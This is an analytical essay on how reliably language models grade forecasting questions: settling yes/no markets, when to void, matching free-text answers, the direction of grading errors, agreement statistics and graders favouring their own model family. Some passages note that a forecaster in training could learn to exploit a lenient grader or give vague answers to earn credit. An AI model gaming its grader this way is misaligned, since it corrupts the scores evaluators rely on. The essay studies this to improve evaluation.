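FutureSearch's agents could search repeatedly, open pages and follow leads. Kota ran one search per question and gave the models excerpts from at most ten sources, published no later than a day after the market's resolution date. That date cutoff can keep a grader from seeing official figures and corrections that appear later, though it makes sense for a forecaster in a backtest. FutureSearch also used stronger models and kept only questions that an agent could probably resolve.

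The studies also used different standards of truth. Kota counted a verdict as right if it matched Kalshi's settlement. Bosse and colleagues relied on one expert, who used AI tools and could have shared some of the tools' mistakes. But the expert could void a question, whereas every question in Kota's set officially resolved yes or no. FutureSearch's grader missed two voids and made two errors on the 97 questions that the expert resolved yes or no, so comparing only yes-or-no questions would widen the gap. Neither study varied one factor at a time, so it is unknown how much each factor contributed.

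Results by subject suggest that evidence matters a great deal. Vass and colleagues, writing for Chainlink, which supplies outside data to blockchains, had GPT-4o settle 1,660 Polymarket outcomes. Their system collected the full text of the pages it cited instead of excerpts.

| Subject | Vass and colleagues | Kota, weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 99.7% | 92.9% |
| Cryptocurrency | 85.0% | 66.1% |
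| Politics | 84.3% | 79.4% |
| All questions | 89.3% | 83.4% |

Vass and colleagues used only markets with more than $100,000 in trades, which the press probably covers better than smaller ones. Kota adds that they didn't exclude events GPT-4o might have seen in training. Their model had the most trouble with time, such as when counting how often Elon Musk tweeted about Dogecoin in March. Rewriting questions with explicit dates improved its accuracy.

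Some questions are hard only because the grader uses the wrong source. News articles seldom give the price of bitcoin at a particular minute, but an exchange's data feed does. The organization behind the UMA token built a grader that writes a short program to query such feeds when a question concerns prices or sports results. *UMA's AI Experiment* (UMA, 2025) reported that this grader was right on 99.3% of those questions. For questions about how often a politician would say a certain word, the grader first had to find a recording and a reliable transcript. It was right on only 72% of these, even excluding markets that the official process had judged too early to settle.

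Establishing that something did not happen is harder still. If the United States had attacked Greenland, news outlets would have reported it, so a lack of reports is good evidence for a no. That reasoning fails for obscure events. One of FutureSearch's questions asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related people or organizations to its sanctions list under certain orders. The Gemini agents got it wrong, because the absence of news reports doesn't show that the list stayed the same. A person could search the official database, but Bosse and colleagues found that most current agents struggle with search forms, pages that load their content after a click, and long PDFs.

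In Kota's examples of failure, the models also treated missing evidence as a reason to answer no. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live* in its 51st season. He did, but the search returned ten articles about the season's hosts that didn't mention him, and all three models answered no. Another question was whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above 6,699.99 before 2026. It did, but all ten sources were forecasts from 2023 and 2024, and the models took the lack of later figures as a sign that the index had never reached that level.

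Kota chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common the habit is. But unlike random errors, which go both ways, errors of this kind turn yeses into noes, which penalizes forecasters who gave the event a high probability.

UMA's grader guards against bad data in a way that an evaluator should not copy. It rejects an answer if Polymarket's price implies at least 85% confidence in the opposite outcome (*Inside UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot*, UMA, 2025). Prices usually move to the right answer once the news is out, so this check can catch a broken data feed. However, a market price is also a forecast. If the evaluator is comparing AI forecasters with the market, or if the forecasters copied the market, the check lets forecasts influence the verdicts used to score them.

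### Reluctance to void

Questions should often be voided when the evidence is missing, and FutureSearch's grader did worst at this. The expert voided three of the 100 checked questions, but the grader had voided only one of those three. In one case, the US government shutdown had stopped data collection. In the other two, the sources named in the criteria didn't publish the necessary figures.

Three cases are too few to estimate a detection rate reliably, but the totals also suggest that the system voided too few questions. If between 1.1% and 8.4% of the full set should have been void, the system should have voided between 16 and 126 questions. It voided five, all on Opus 4.5's recommendation. The three Gemini agents would have voided none. Opus saw only the questions on which the Gemini agents disagreed, so a question that should have been void could not be voided if all three gave the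 same answer.

Bosse and colleagues blame a bias in Gemini 3 Pro, which tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. One question asked whether the US Department of Transportation would list any 2025 grants from a road safety program on its website between 15 October and 31 December. Grading took place in January, when nobody could tell from the live page alone what it had shown in December. Gemini read the current page, saw a "last updated" date within the period, and settled the question. Opus either found archived copies of the page or, with a different prompt, concluded that nobody could verify the answer.

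The prompt probably contributed too. Its instructions were to answer yes or no, and the verdict field accepted only "True" or "False". It mentioned annulment only in passing, once as something a losing bettor might try to obtain and once as a possible weakness for the model to point out. It also called for an "extremely literal" interpretation of the criteria, which amounts to using the strict reading throughout. That treats all forecasters alike but doesn't help when the source lacks the needed information. Bosse and colleagues don't report a run in which void was a listed option, so we don't know how much the model and the prompt each contributed.

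A grader that resolves questions it should void can distort measured calibration in one direction. Suppose 4% of questions at every probability level should be void, and the grader resolves all of them no for lack of evidence. Events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster puts at 90% will then appear to happen 86.4% of the time (0.96 × 90%), and those at 50% will appear to happen 48% of the time. The grader's error makes the forecaster look too inclined to expect events.

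Research on other tasks suggests that a more capable model won't necessarily solve this. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of office-style tasks, such as booking travel or checking documents. An agent should complete one task in each pair. The other task contains a single change, such as two records that contradict each other, and the agent should decline it or ask for clarification. A model earns credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and skill at abstaining was largely independent of skill at completing tasks.

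An evaluator can test a grader in the same way. Each test question would have two versions, one with its source intact and one with the decisive figure removed. A grader that resolves the first correctly and voids the second can tell missing evidence from a "no" answer. Counting voids alone would not show this, because a grader could void more questions by giving up sooner.

Changing the grader's instructions may be an easy improvement. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that training models to reason at length made them worse at declining unanswerable questions, but that a prompt describing when not to answer helped both ordinary and reasoning models. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models' internal states reflected whether a problem was solvable, even when their answers didn't identify it as unsolvable. If that also holds for graders, allowing void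 verdicts and giving a clear rule for them may be enough to recover some of the missing ones. The prompt could, for instance, require a void verdict if the named source has not published the figure by a certain date.

It also helps to separate void from "too early". UMA's grader can return yes, no, an even split or "too early". If it returns "too early", it waits five minutes and tries again. This option matters because more than 80% of disputes over proposed outcomes are about timing, according to UMA. The cautious design lowers the grader's overall accuracy, which was about 78% over more than 3,000 markets but 95% on those the official process resolved yes or no. (UMA also advertised "upwards of 90%", which may be why Kota gives 90% in one place and 78% in another.) An evaluator with more time can run the grader again next month when it returns "too early", and keep void for questions that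 more time won't settle.

### What a forced verdict loses

A question can also lack a clear answer when all the facts are known, because its wording allows more than one. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, examine what happens when a language model settles on one interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones. They call this ambiguity collapse, and they say it bypasses the discussion through which people normally work out what such a term should mean.

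Yes-or-no questions can contain two kinds of unclear term. An ambiguous term has several separate meanings, as "release" does if it can mean either an announcement or public access. A vague term has one meaning with an uncertain boundary, as when "public access" leaves open how many people must have access. If the model must give a single verdict in either case, the user doesn't learn that another reasonable interpretation existed, and a borderline case gets the same label as a clear one.

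A forecasting test uses the grader's label directly to compute the score. For the waiting-list launch, the results table shows only the score under the interpretation the grader chose, and that score looks as certain as the score for a question about a football match. The evaluator can't tell how much the average depends on the grader's interpretations, and misses the chance to reword similar questions next time.

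Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that people and institutions settle ambiguous terms all the time, but argue that language models are different because one model's tendencies affect an enormous number of cases, users tend to treat its fluent answer as final, and there is usually no procedure for appeal. The first worry matters less in forecasting, because an evaluator wants the same interpretation to apply to every forecaster, and a model that always interprets "release" the same way provides that. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also accept that models often have to choose one interpretation to be useful, and they object only where the choice causes one of the harms they list.

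A bigger problem is the lack of an appeal. Polymarket's traders can dispute an outcome, but in an automated benchmark nobody may ever read the verdict. FutureSearch's prompt partly makes up for this by requiring the model to write an argument that would convince someone who had just lost money on the question, list every search and link it used, and name the weakest steps. This gives a later reviewer specific points to dispute.

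The evidence on voiding gives the argument only limited support. All three questions that FutureSearch's expert voided lacked data, and none depended on the meaning of a word. A grader that invents an answer when the data are missing makes a serious mistake, but it isn't choosing among legitimate interpretations. The question set was also poorly suited to detecting ambiguity collapse, because the filters had already removed most ambiguous questions.

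Disputed questions would be a better place to look. Qwen Max almost always repeated its answer on the Polymarket disputes that Wen and colleagues studied. Gur-Arieh and colleagues would predict such firmness about contested questions. But if most disputes are about timing, many of those questions had a clear answer and the firmness was justified. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) documents the underlying problem in other grading tasks, such as rating whether a comment is toxic, where several ratings can be correct depending on how one reads the instructions. No one has measured how often a grader's answer hides a real ambiguity in a forecasting question.

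An evaluator can detect ambiguity by asking the model for two verdicts, one on the strict reading and one on the lenient reading. The wording matters only when the verdicts differ. The outcome is then a near miss, and the evaluator can apply the rule the question specified in advance, or void the question if it specified none. This adds one line to the grader's output. It works only if the model can find the other reading, which the evaluator can check with invented cases such as the waiting list.

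### Sending doubtful cases to a person

Few evaluators can have people resolve every question, but a grader can help them choose which questions need a person. Kota tried two signals for this, whether the three models agreed and how confident they were on average. Kota used the median confidence, 0.91, as the threshold for high confidence.

| Verdicts | Questions | Right |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree, high confidence | 563 | 97.9% |
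| All three agree, lower confidence | 415 | 75.4% |
| Two against one | 211 | 57.8% |

Agreement among the models isn't enough to make a verdict reliable. All three models agreed in 114 of the majority vote's 203 errors. Confidence separates most of these from the reliable verdicts, since only 12 of the 114 came with high confidence. When the models disagreed, Kota could learn almost nothing from confidence.

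FutureSearch's expert needed 13 minutes per question, which gives a way to estimate how much time a stricter policy would take. The last column assumes that the person is always right.

| Sent to a person | Questions | Hours of work | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 82.9% |
| Split votes | 211 | 46 | 90.4% |
| Split votes and agreement with lower confidence | 626 | 136 | 99.0% |

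The third policy takes half the human work of resolving every question by hand and has an error rate of about 1%. Those figures may be optimistic, because Kota set the confidence threshold and measured its success on the same questions. Another set of models could be confident on different questions, so an evaluator would need to set the threshold again using questions with known answers.

FutureSearch used disagreement in a similar way but sent the disputed questions to another model. That saved money, but it couldn't catch a mistake that all three agents made. Kota suggests letting each model abstain, so that two abstentions and a single yes would go to a person instead of counting as a yes. Models might then abstain in some cases where they would otherwise all give the same wrong answer. In the Glen Powell case, abstaining because the sources didn't contain the answer would have been better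 than answering no.

Scoring only the questions on which the models agree with high confidence would avoid the human work, but it would change what the test measures. Kota's system was right on 93% of sports questions but only 58% of questions about companies, so the scored questions would probably be disproportionately about sports. A forecaster that is good at sports and poor at business would get a higher score than it would on the full set.

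If 136 hours is too much, the evaluator can have a person resolve a random 100 of the 626 doubtful questions and count each of those 100 questions 6.26 times in the average score. This takes about 22 hours. The average is noisier than if a person resolved all 626, but the doubtful questions keep their proper weight.

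## Letting a language model grade free-text answers

A free-text question, unlike a yes-or-no question, needs a separate verdict for each different answer. OpenForesight, a set of forecasting questions that language models wrote from news articles, includes the question "Who will be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025?" The forecaster gives a name and the probability that it is right. Parliament confirmed Yulia Svyrydenko.

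A program that requires an exact match to "Yulia Svyrydenko" would reject the correct answers "Svyrydenko" and "Yuliia Svyrydenko". A program that accepts any answer sharing part of the name would also accept "Yulia Tymoshenko", a different politician. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari et al., 2026) describes the same problem with the FBI, whose name has many valid forms. A language model that does answer matching receives the question, the known answer and the forecaster's answer, so grading doesn't require knowing who governs Ukraine.

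Having the reference answer helps a grader more than being a larger model. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) measured how well graders agreed with correct verdicts on mathematics problems, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. DeepSeek v3 scored 0.72 without the reference answer and 0.98 with it. A model about 400 times smaller scored 0.97 with the reference answer. On exam questions answered in words, the best graders given a reference answer agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human did.

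Those results apply to questions with one correct answer. Chandak and colleagues dropped more than half of their exam questions to meet that condition, and they didn't test what happens when a model gives a vague answer or several answers to improve its chance of being marked correct.

### Answers that are almost right

*SanSi*, a paper on a model for answering questions, uses a grading scheme with four labels, of which only "correct" earns credit. Applied to the Ukraine question, *SanSi* (2026) would give these results:

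| Answer | Label | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| "Svyrydenko" | Correct | Yes |
| "A minister in the outgoing government" | Partial (too broad) | No |
| "Yulia Svyrydenko or Denys Shmyhal" | Hedged | No |
| "Denys Shmyhal" | Wrong | No |

The grader in that paper labelled all 9,144 exact matches correct. It also rejected all 499 answers that the researchers had paired with a different question. These are easy cases, so they don't show how reliably the grader recognizes a partial or hedged answer.

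Other projects grade more leniently. *StanceFlip* (2026), a test of predicting when people change position in a conversation, tells its grader to accept an answer "contained within" the correct one. If the grading model fails to respond, a program accepts any answer that contains the correct text or is part of it. On the Ukraine question, that program would accept both "Yulia" and the answer with two names.

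A grader can also give partial credit. FactForm, which Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, built for factual questions, gives 0.25 to an answer with several candidates. If its other evidence doesn't settle the matter, it gives 0.6 to an answer with only some of the requested items and 0.85 to one that is right but too broad. This is reasonable for a quiz, where a broad answer shows some knowledge. In forecasting, a broad answer is also more likely to come true, so generous credit rewards the forecaster for saying less. (Published predictions raise the same issue when only part of a prediction comes true.)

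An answer can also be right about the event and wrong about the actor. Another question asked who would give Harvard one week to hand over records for a review of its exchange visitor program. The correct answer was Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State. One model answered Kristi Noem, the Secretary of Homeland Security, who had earlier given Harvard 72 hours to provide information. A lenient grader might give the model credit for correctly predicting a government demand for records, but the question asked who would make the demand, so the model's answer is wrong.

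### What one lenient verdict is worth

The model that answered "Kristi Noem" was an early version of OpenForecaster, which Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained on OpenForesight in December 2025. They started from Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. The forecaster gives one answer and a probability *q* that it is right, and its score is

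- 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the answer matches;
- −*q*² if it doesn't.

Higher scores are better, unlike with the ordinary Brier score. A forecaster who puts 0% on its answer scores 0 whether the answer is judged right or wrong. The formula for a match expands to 2*q* − *q*², and a wrong answer scores −*q*², so changing a verdict from wrong to right adds 2*q*.

| Confidence | Score if wrong | Score if right | Gain from a false credit |
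|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.01 | 0.19 | 0.2 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 90% | −0.81 | 0.99 | 1.8 |

A false credit raises the forecaster's score nine times as much at 90% confidence as at 10%. It never lowers the score, because *q* is the forecaster's confidence in its own answer, whereas leniency towards yes on a yes-or-no question can.

The Harvard question shows how this could mislead a developer. The model put 95% on Noem before training, 70% on Noem partway through, and 70% on Rubio later.

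| Answer | Strict grader | Grader who also accepts Noem |
|---|---|---|
| Noem, 95% | −0.90 | 1.00 |
| Noem, 70% | −0.49 | 0.91 |
| Rubio, 70% | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The strict grader records a large improvement. With the lenient grader, the original mistake gets the highest score of the three.

Leniency can also make a vague answer score better than a specific one. If the grader accepts an answer with probability *c*, the expected score is 2*cq* − *q*², which reaches its maximum of *c*² when *q* equals *c*. Suppose the best available name has a 40% chance of being right. An honest forecast of that name has an expected score of 0.16. Now suppose "a minister in the outgoing government" has a 90% chance of being true, and the grader accepts half of such answers when they are true. The vague answer is then accepted with probability 0.45, so its expected score can reach 0.45², or about 0.20.

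Grading errors matter more when the score is used for training. Chandak and colleagues found that a model trained on this score alone answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time, because a correct guess at low confidence earned so little. They added one point for every match, which cut such answers to about 4%. With that change, marking a wrong answer correct raises its reward by 1 + 2*q*, so a wrong guess at 10% confidence gains 1.2 points, compared with 0.2 under the original score.

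### Building questions that a grader can match

The OpenForecaster team tried to make matching easy by choosing questions carefully. They collected about 248,000 articles from Forbes, CNN, the Hindustan Times, Deutsche Welle and the Irish Times, published between June 2023 and April 2025. DeepSeek v3 drafted up to three questions from each article. Every question came with background, a source, a date, an answer format and a short answer taken from the text. Another model, Llama 4 Maverick, then checked the drafts.

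| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Drafted | 744,963 |
| Passed the validity check | 295,274 |
| Best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Answer no longer visible in the question | 150,500 |
| Suitable type of answer | 62,279 |
| Resolved after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 |

The validity check rejected 60% of the drafts. It required the article to support both the question and the answer, the question to be forward-looking, and the answer to be definite and known by the publication date. Drafts most often failed because the article didn't point unambiguously to the given answer. For example, if an article mentions three companies that invested in a startup, "Which company invested?" has no single answer to match against.

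More than 40% of the questions selected after this check contained the answer, usually in the background or criteria. A model rewrote those passages, and a text search removed the questions that still contained it. The team also dropped questions with numerical answers, where it is unclear how close a forecast must be to count as correct. About 45% of the remaining answers are people's names and 20% are places.

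For the final test, the researchers used other news outlets and a stronger model to write 1,000 questions. They kept those that a model with web search could answer and that resolved late enough, then read the kept questions themselves and rejected any with several possible answers. This left 302 questions.

The researchers checked the grading by reading the original and trained models' answers to 207 validation questions. The two graders, Qwen3-4B and Llama 4 Scout, gave the same verdict about 97% of the time, and the researchers agreed with them over 95% of the time. They used Qwen3-4B for training and Llama 4 Scout for testing, so that a forecaster that had learned to exploit one grader would not automatically benefit in the test.

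These are good results for small, cheap models, but they come from questions chosen to have short, unique answers. The published figures also don't show how many of the errors were wrong answers marked correct. The grader marked OpenForecaster correct on 33% of the test questions. If 5% of all its verdicts were wrong, the true figure could be between 28% (all errors were wrong answers marked correct) and 38% (all were correct answers marked wrong).

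Even a small rate of grading errors could matter. In one experiment, training on free-text questions raised the average validation score from −0.009 to 0.086. The score would rise by the same amount if the grader marked a wrong answer as correct on about one question in 19, with the model 90% confident in each of those answers. This is a worst case, because the same grader scored the model before and after training, and errors would account for the whole gain only if they all occurred after training.

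### When the known answer is incomplete

Some questions with several right answers get past the filters. One validation question asked which country would face a new 25% US tariff in an announcement by 30 July 2025. The reference answer was India, and the untrained model lost 0.72 points for putting 85% on South Korea. Donald Trump had announced a 25% tariff on South Korean goods on 7 July, and the question's published wording doesn't exclude that announcement. A grader that correctly finds that "South Korea" doesn't match "India" will therefore deny credit for an answer that fits the question.

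Feng and colleagues found that, on factual questions, graders that relied on reference answers erred mostly by rejecting correct answers. Across 624 answers, the graders wrongly gave credit only five times but wrongly denied it 66 times, mostly because the list of acceptable answers was incomplete.

When a grader marks a correct answer wrong (a false denial), it favors cautious forecasters. If two forecasters give the same correct answer, one with 90% confidence and the other with 60%, a false denial lowers the first one's score by 1.8 points and the second one's by 1.2. When the grader marks a shared wrong answer correct (a false credit), the more confident forecaster gains more. Feng and colleagues prove that, under the Brier score, each grading error shifts the comparison between two sets of confidences in the same answers by twice the gap between their confidences in the misgraded answer.

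They also show that grading errors can reverse a conclusion. They compared a model's stated confidences with adjusted ones on 141 answers. The adjusted confidences looked better by 0.239 Brier points when the answers were graded by exact text matching, which missed 42% of the correct answers. They were worse by 0.103 (95% interval 0.033 to 0.166) when humans graded the answers. On a new set of questions, the adjusted confidences were worse by only 0.017, with an interval that included zero, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

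FactForm tries to solve the problem by looking up evidence when an answer doesn't match the reference. It searches using only the question, so a wrong answer can't bias the search towards evidence that supports it. On new answers, FactForm deducted an average of 0.08 from correct answers, compared with 0.20 for the best ordinary model grader. But it gave wrong answers an average of 0.07 credit, up from 0.03. For a forecasting question, an evaluator could get some of the benefit by searching once for other valid answers and adding them to the reference list before grading anyone.

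### Sixty graders with similar accuracy and different errors

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, October 2026) is the most detailed comparison of grading setups. It combined ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort into 60 graders. Each graded the same 600 answers by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The graders saw the question and the correct answer along with Gemini's answer. The error rates may not carry over to short answers about news events, because the study used exam answers rather than forecasts.

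Average accuracy was 96.5%, and all 60 graders scored between 92.7% and 98.3%. The graders differed much more in the direction of their errors. The table gives totals for the 12,000 verdicts made with each prompt, with the counts of each kind of error calculated from the published percentages.

| Prompt | Accuracy | False credits | False denials | False credits as share of errors | Accuracy on ambiguous answers |
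|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 96.6% | 330 | 76 | 81% | 61.8% |
| With a few examples | 96.8% | 283 | 103 | 73% | 65.0% |
| Detailed | 96.0% | 249 | 226 | 52% | 66.3% |

The detailed prompt removed a quarter of the false credits but tripled the false denials. One likely reason for the extra false denials is that the prompt required the grader to check the reasoning as well as the final answer, and to reject the whole response if it contained a critical error. A correct answer with a flawed derivation would then fail. Such a rule is unsuitable when an evaluator wants to know only whether a forecast named the right person.

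The choice of model mattered even more. Gemini 3.7 Flash made about 208 false credits in 3,600 verdicts, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b made about 32. False credits made up 97% of Gemini's errors, compared with 43% for gpt-oss. DeepSeek V4 Pro was among the most accurate graders with the minimal prompt, but the detailed prompt raised its false denials from 4 to 54 in 1,200 verdicts. Lowering the reasoning effort barely changed accuracy or the balance between false credits and false denials.

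The 47 answers that Vaugrante and Hagendorff classified as ambiguous made up 8% of the set but accounted for 79% of all errors. Two graders that differed only in their model disagreed on more than a third of these answers.

Both accuracy figures partly reflect how the researchers decided which verdicts were correct. When at least 90% of the graders agreed on an answer, the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct. This settled 553 of the 600 answers, including 429 on which all 60 graders agreed. Under this rule, a mistake shared by all the graders counts as a success, so the 96.5% may be too high. People judged the other 47 answers by hand. Low accuracy on this ambiguous group is unsurprising, because it contains the answers on which the graders disagreed most.

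### The same accuracy with two reported results

The direction of a grader's errors affects the result even when its accuracy stays the same. If 200 of 1,000 forecasts are right, a grader that is 95% accurate makes 50 errors. With the minimal prompt's mix of errors, about 41 are false credits and nine are false denials, so the grader marks 232 forecasts as right, or 23.2%. With the detailed prompt's mix, 26 are false credits and 24 are false denials, so it marks 202 as right, or 20.2%.

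If the forecaster put 20% on every answer, its true average score is 0.040. The minimal prompt's mix raises it to 0.053, and the detailed prompt's mix raises it to 0.041.

The detailed prompt looks better here because its false credits and false denials happen to cancel out. With it, the grader denies 12% of right answers and credits only 3% of wrong ones, but there are four times as many wrong answers as right ones. An even-handed grader that erred on 5% of each would make 40 false credits and ten false denials, which is close to the minimal prompt's mix.

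If those rates stay the same for a better forecaster who is right 60% of the time, a grader with the detailed prompt's mix of errors would report 54.1% accuracy, and one with the minimal prompt's mix would report 59.4%. The false-credit formula explains the difference. An evaluator therefore needs both error rates, and should measure them on forecasts with a share of right answers similar to that of the forecasts being graded.

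### Why 95% agreement can mean little

Without correct verdicts to compare against, evaluators often report how often two graders agree. This can be misleading if both graders reject almost everything. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. It describes a September 2026 test called IdeaForecastBench, in which a model reads machine-learning papers on one topic up to a certain date and predicts five research ideas. A search finds the ten most similar later papers for each idea, and a grader decides whether any of those papers carries out the idea. The researchers ran the test on 52 topics at 12 dates each, or 624 times in all.

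GPT-4.1 generated five ideas per case from a summary of recent papers. At least one idea matched a paper in 75.6% of cases when GPT-4.1 mini was the grader and in 82.2% when Qwen3.5-9B graded the same ideas, even though the two graders had agreed on 95.0% of idea-paper pairs.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

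Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The figures of 0.72 and 0.98 for DeepSeek v3 are values of Scott's pi, which is nearly the same measure. Kappa for the two graders was 0.538. The table shows 1,000 pairs that would produce about this result if both graders accepted the same number.

| | Qwen accepts | Qwen rejects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT accepts | 33 | 25 |
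| GPT rejects | 25 | 917 |

The graders agree on 950 pairs, but 917 of those are rejections. Two graders who each accepted 58 pairs at random would agree about 89% of the time, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.89) / (1 − 0.89), or about 0.54. Of the 83 pairs that at least one grader accepted, both accepted only 33.

The 97% agreement between OpenForecaster's graders is much stronger evidence. Accuracy on that validation set was about 40%, so two graders accepting answers at random at that rate would agree 52% of the time. That gives a kappa of about 0.94, though even a high kappa can't rule out mistakes that both graders make.

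Some of the Qwen grader's outputs in IdeaForecastBench were unusable, which limits the comparison, so Li and colleagues treat the Qwen results as provisional. For one forecasting system, every judgment failed in 72 of the 624 cases, and the system's score fell from 0.545 with the GPT grader to 0.296 with Qwen. Those 72 cases can explain at most 0.12 of the 0.25 drop, though other failures may explain more. Failures are less likely to explain the rise from 0.756 to 0.822, because a failed judgment can't create a match.

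People also find this task hard. In an earlier version of the study, eight annotators judged whether papers matched ideas, and their agreement was only 0.135 on a multi-rater kappa. Using a different model will not fix a grading rule that people interpret so differently.

Broad ideas also matched more often. Li and colleagues had a model rate how general each idea was without showing it the later papers. The share that matched rose from 20.5% among the most specific ideas to 40.6% among the most general. The correlation was weak (0.17), and the broader ideas came from different models and methods than the specific ones, so breadth may not be the cause. But we would expect this pattern if vague answers were easier to match.

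### Whether graders favor their own family

A model that grades answers from its own company's other models might favor them. The simplest check is whether it rates those answers higher than other companies' answers, but this confuses bias with quality, because a fair grader would also rate them higher if they were better.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, avoided this problem by comparing how different graders judged the same family's answers. Models from four families chose the better of two answers, with no reference answer. The answers from a grader's own family came from a different model in that family, so no model judged its own text. The Yi grader gave Yi's answers 49.7% of its support, which would look neutral without the other graders' average of 42.1%. Qwen's grader gave Qwen's answers 62.0%, against 54.4% from the others. Graders from all four families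 favored their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

Familiarity may explain much of this. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) found in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that language models rated text more highly than people did when the models could easily predict it, whether or not they had written it. Awuni and colleagues found that accounting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, although this doesn't prove that familiarity causes the bias.

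Models also favor their own answers in specialized fields. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that ranked answers to medical questions placed its own answer higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average.

Other studies found no consistent bias. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found no strong pattern of graders favoring their own families. *UDA* (2025) found that some models overrated their own answers by up to 90% relative to other judges, while others underrated theirs by up to 38%. In IdeaForecastBench, the Qwen3.5 grader gave Qwen3.5's best set of ideas 0.498, compared with 0.532 from GPT-4.1 mini, though the failed judgments may have contributed to the gap.

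Chandak and colleagues, whose evidence is the most relevant to answer matching, saw no sign of self-preference when graders from the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen families had a reference answer. That fits the familiarity explanation, since a two-word name has little style for a grader to recognize. But a reference answer may not always remove the bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, found self-preference both with and without a reference answer, though including one changed the size of the bias in most cases.

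Gemini 3.7 Flash's many false credits could also come from leniency toward its own model family, because all the answers in that study came from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Vaugrante and Hagendorff raise this possibility, but the model might credit wrong answers from other companies' models just as often. Having it grade answers from several companies would show whether it does.

For short answers with a clear reference, family bias is probably a smaller problem than the choice of prompt or a grader's general leniency. It could still matter for near misses, where the reference leaves room for judgment. The simplest precaution is to use a grader from a model family that isn't being tested.

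If every good grader is also being evaluated, an evaluator can use a panel and exclude each model from grading its own answers. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) did this with five graders and counted ties as incorrect. This combination puts models on the panel at a disadvantage, because their answers need approval from three of four graders, while other models' answers need three of five. If each grader has an independent 50% chance of accepting a doubtful answer, the answer passes 31% of the time when it comes from a panel member and 50% of the time otherwise. Adding a substitute whenever a grader is excluded would give every answer five votes.

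## Grading long-range predictions and scenarios

Someone grading a prediction from an old book or blog post first has to decide what it claimed, and that gets harder as the years pass. Matching short answers is easier because the grader already has the right answer to compare them with.

The words in a long-range prediction can change meaning before anyone grades it. In the late 1990s the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". By then people carried smartphones in their jackets and wore iPods on their sleeves. Whether that fulfills the prediction depends on what "personal computer" and "embedded" mean.

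The measures used in a forecast can also change before it is graded. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made predictions using a measure from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR rates a model by the length of the coding tasks it can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. METR later updated its set of tasks, so Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, had to adjust for the change before comparing the scenario with reality. They expect the measure to become harder to use as models improve. The scenario also contains no predictions about some benchmarks they now consider important, because those benchmarks didn't exist when they wrote it.

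Predictions written in prose often don't include a threshold for judging them correct. The scenario described companies "frequently" updating their models by late 2025. One reader took this to mean daily or weekly training on the latest news, and gave the prediction a B or B minus. The scenario's authors counted it as correct because companies were releasing new versions more often.

Few long-range predictions by language models can have reached their deadlines, because the models have been making forecasts for only a few years. Most of the available examples are predictions by people, but a model's predictions in prose would raise the same problems.

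### AI 2027 and the choice of average

*AI 2027* describes how AI might progress from 2025 to the end of 2027, by which time it far exceeds human ability. In February 2026, two of its authors, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, graded the part about 2025. They estimated a pace of progress for the numerical predictions. A pace of 100% means that events moved as fast as in the scenario, and 50% means half as fast.

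They reported a pace of about 65%. They averaged the predictions within each category, such as compute (the computing power used to build AI), and then averaged the categories. Across the individual predictions, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%.

The choice of average matters because the authors use the pace to revise their dates. The scenario's "takeoff", the period from AI that fully automates coding to superintelligence, lasts through 2027. It ends about 33 months after the scenario's publication, or about 51 months at 65% of the scenario's pace. The authors give the dates in the first row below, and the other rows use the same calculation.

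| Average | Pace | Takeoff at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| By category | 65% | Late 2027 to mid-2029 |
| Mean of individual predictions | 75% | Summer 2027 to the end of 2028 |
| Median of individual predictions | 84% | Spring 2027 to mid-2028 |

The end of the takeoff moves by about a year between the first row and the last. (The authors also expect growth in compute and staff to slow, which shifts their own range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.)

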